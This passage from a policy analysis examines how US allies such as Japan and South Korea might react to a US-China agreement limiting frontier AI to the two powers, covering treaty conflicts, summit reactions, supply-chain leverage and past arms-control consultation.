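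Murano thinks the best answer to the paradox is for the United States and Japan to regain their conventional superiority, though he expects their budgets to make this difficult. AI might help with targeting, drones or the defence of military networks. Equal limits that held American military systems to China's level could prevent this, whereas admitting nuclear vulnerability would only acknowledge an existing weakness. Exempting the armed forces would meet much of Japan's concern, but it would make forbidden training runs harder for inspectors to detect.

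The draft agreement by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues would conflict with US defence treaties because it permits attacks on forbidden AI projects as a last resort. If China fired missiles at such a project near Osaka, the United States would be bound by its promise to Beijing to accept the strike, but in its 1960 security treaty with Japan it declared that it would act against an armed attack on Japanese territory. Negotiators could remove the conflict by limiting such attacks to the two holders' own territory, but the agreement would then be much weaker against third countries.

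Allies may also come to rely more on American AI. If their armed forces depended on American models to defend their networks, they would need assurance that Washington would not switch off or degrade those models to please Beijing. Such a promise would be closer to the nuclear guarantee, and allies would have similar reasons to worry about an agreement that weakened it.

### How allies reacted to the summits

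When Trump announced a meeting of "the G2" in October 2025, the term alarmed several partners. *Trump’s seemingly offhand reference to a ‘G2’ hands status to China* (Tang, 2025) quotes the former Biden official Mira Rapp-Hooper, who said the term is unpopular in Japan, Australia and India because people there "hear the United States deferring to Chinese preferences in Asia". The economist C. Fred Bergsten, who had proposed a G2 twenty years earlier, replied that it did not mean the two countries "telling the rest of the world what to do". However, an AI agreement that made the United States and China the only two holders would involve telling other countries what not to build.

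After the Beijing summit in May 2026, Japan and South Korea hurried to find out what Trump had agreed to. Caixin's *Asian Allies Rush to Consult Trump After His China Visit* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi spoke with Trump by phone for about 15 minutes while he flew home. She got a fuller account in September. *Japón ante el nuevo entendimiento entre Trump y Xi* (Ríos, 2026) says Takaichi called Trump's briefing fairly detailed and presented it as proof of a solid alliance. Ríos thinks the call itself was revealing, because it showed that Tokyo needed to hear directly from Trump what had happened.

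Liu welcomes the lower tension between Washington and Beijing but expects allies to be "briefed afterward" about decisions on technology controls and Taiwan. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Trump-Xi Summit* reports the same fear in Indonesia, that the two powers will manage disputes in the South China Sea without it. Chatham House's *Trump’s approach to Taiwan could jeopardize its future* (2026) warns that Washington might fold its allies' interests into a framework with China, and that allies who felt "managed rather than defended" might seek their own nuclear weapons. IGCC's *Allies Navigate the Trump-Xi Summit*, from a University of California institute, advises allies to prepare for Trump to sacrifice their interests.

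The allies worried again in the autumn. *Trump-Xi summit leaves Japan and South Korea feeling like bargaining chips* (Roy, 2026) remarked that the two countries could only envy Xi's welcome in Washington. Before the Shenzhen meeting, Tokyo feared a deal that would endanger Japanese security, according to *Jedna sila izrazito se boji dogovora Amerike i Kine* (Ryall, 2026). Europeans were more concerned about Ukraine. They expected Trump to take positions on it without asking them, according to *U.S. allies on edge as Trump heads to summit* (Ravid, 2026).

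Most of these reactions are about Taiwan, trade and Ukraine, and come from commentators and former officials, who can be franker than governments but do not speak for them. The reactions show that allies dislike being left out, but not what allies think of equal AI rights for China, which no government has yet asked them to accept.

### Why allies might accept a bargain

Allies would benefit from anything that made a war between the United States and China less likely, since much of the fighting might take place on or near their territory. They would also benefit if the two countries kept dangerous models from criminals. Al Majalla's *Japan's read on the Trump–Xi summit* suggests that Japan, though still wary of a G2, could serve as a bridge between Washington and Beijing.

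Dunn makes a similar case about nuclear vulnerability. He thinks Washington should acknowledge it only as part of a package that reduces risks for both sides. He also thinks allies' concerns would be easier to satisfy than Congress's if the administration explained its reasons and kept allies informed from the start. An AI agreement could be handled the same way. Tokyo might object to a surprise announcement that China was an equal, but it might support a text with the same duties if it had helped write the parts about military exemptions and Taiwan.

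Allies that disapproved could not easily stop an American president. They have no vote in the Senate, and their technology agreements with Washington are not binding. Most also depend on the United States for their defence, so they can protest but cannot readily change sides.

Allies would have more power once the agreement was in force. The holders would need the Netherlands to control lithography machines, Japan to control the purest materials and South Korea to control memory chips. An ally that thought the deal unfair could enforce these controls slowly or start its own frontier project. An ally is less likely to seek nuclear weapons, but Cronin and Tsujihiro, in *Trump-Xi Summit’s Nuclear Shadow over Asia*, doubt that the current American military posture can fully restrain Japan and South Korea in the long run.

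### What consultation would have to cover

Telling allies about an agreement only after it was finished would do little to secure their cooperation. They would want to know beforehand whether data centres in their countries counted towards an American limit, which military uses of AI it exempted, and whether Chinese inspectors could enter their laboratories. Each would also need to know what access to American models it would get for staying below the frontier, and what would happen if a later president withdrew that access. Companies such as ASML would want any change in export controls to apply to them and their American competitors at the same time. Taiwan would need separate talks, because Beijing would object to its presence in the main ones.

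Some of this could go through existing channels. CSIS's *Kishida's Realism Diplomacy* proposes a regular mechanism for Japan and the United States to plan deterrence and arms control together, including how to manage the nuclear relationship with China. The two governments could add AI to its agenda. Pax Silica is a less suitable forum for the most sensitive questions, because it has 25 signatories and is mainly about supply chains.

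Washington has previously given allies a say in its dealings with a rival. While Washington was negotiating the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in the 1960s, NATO set up a Nuclear Planning Group in which members without nuclear weapons could discuss American plans for using them. Twenty years later, Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev provisionally agreed to remove medium-range missiles from Europe but leave the Soviet Union 100 warheads in Asia. Japan objected to remaining within their range, and the treaty the two leaders signed in 1987 abolished the missiles in both places.
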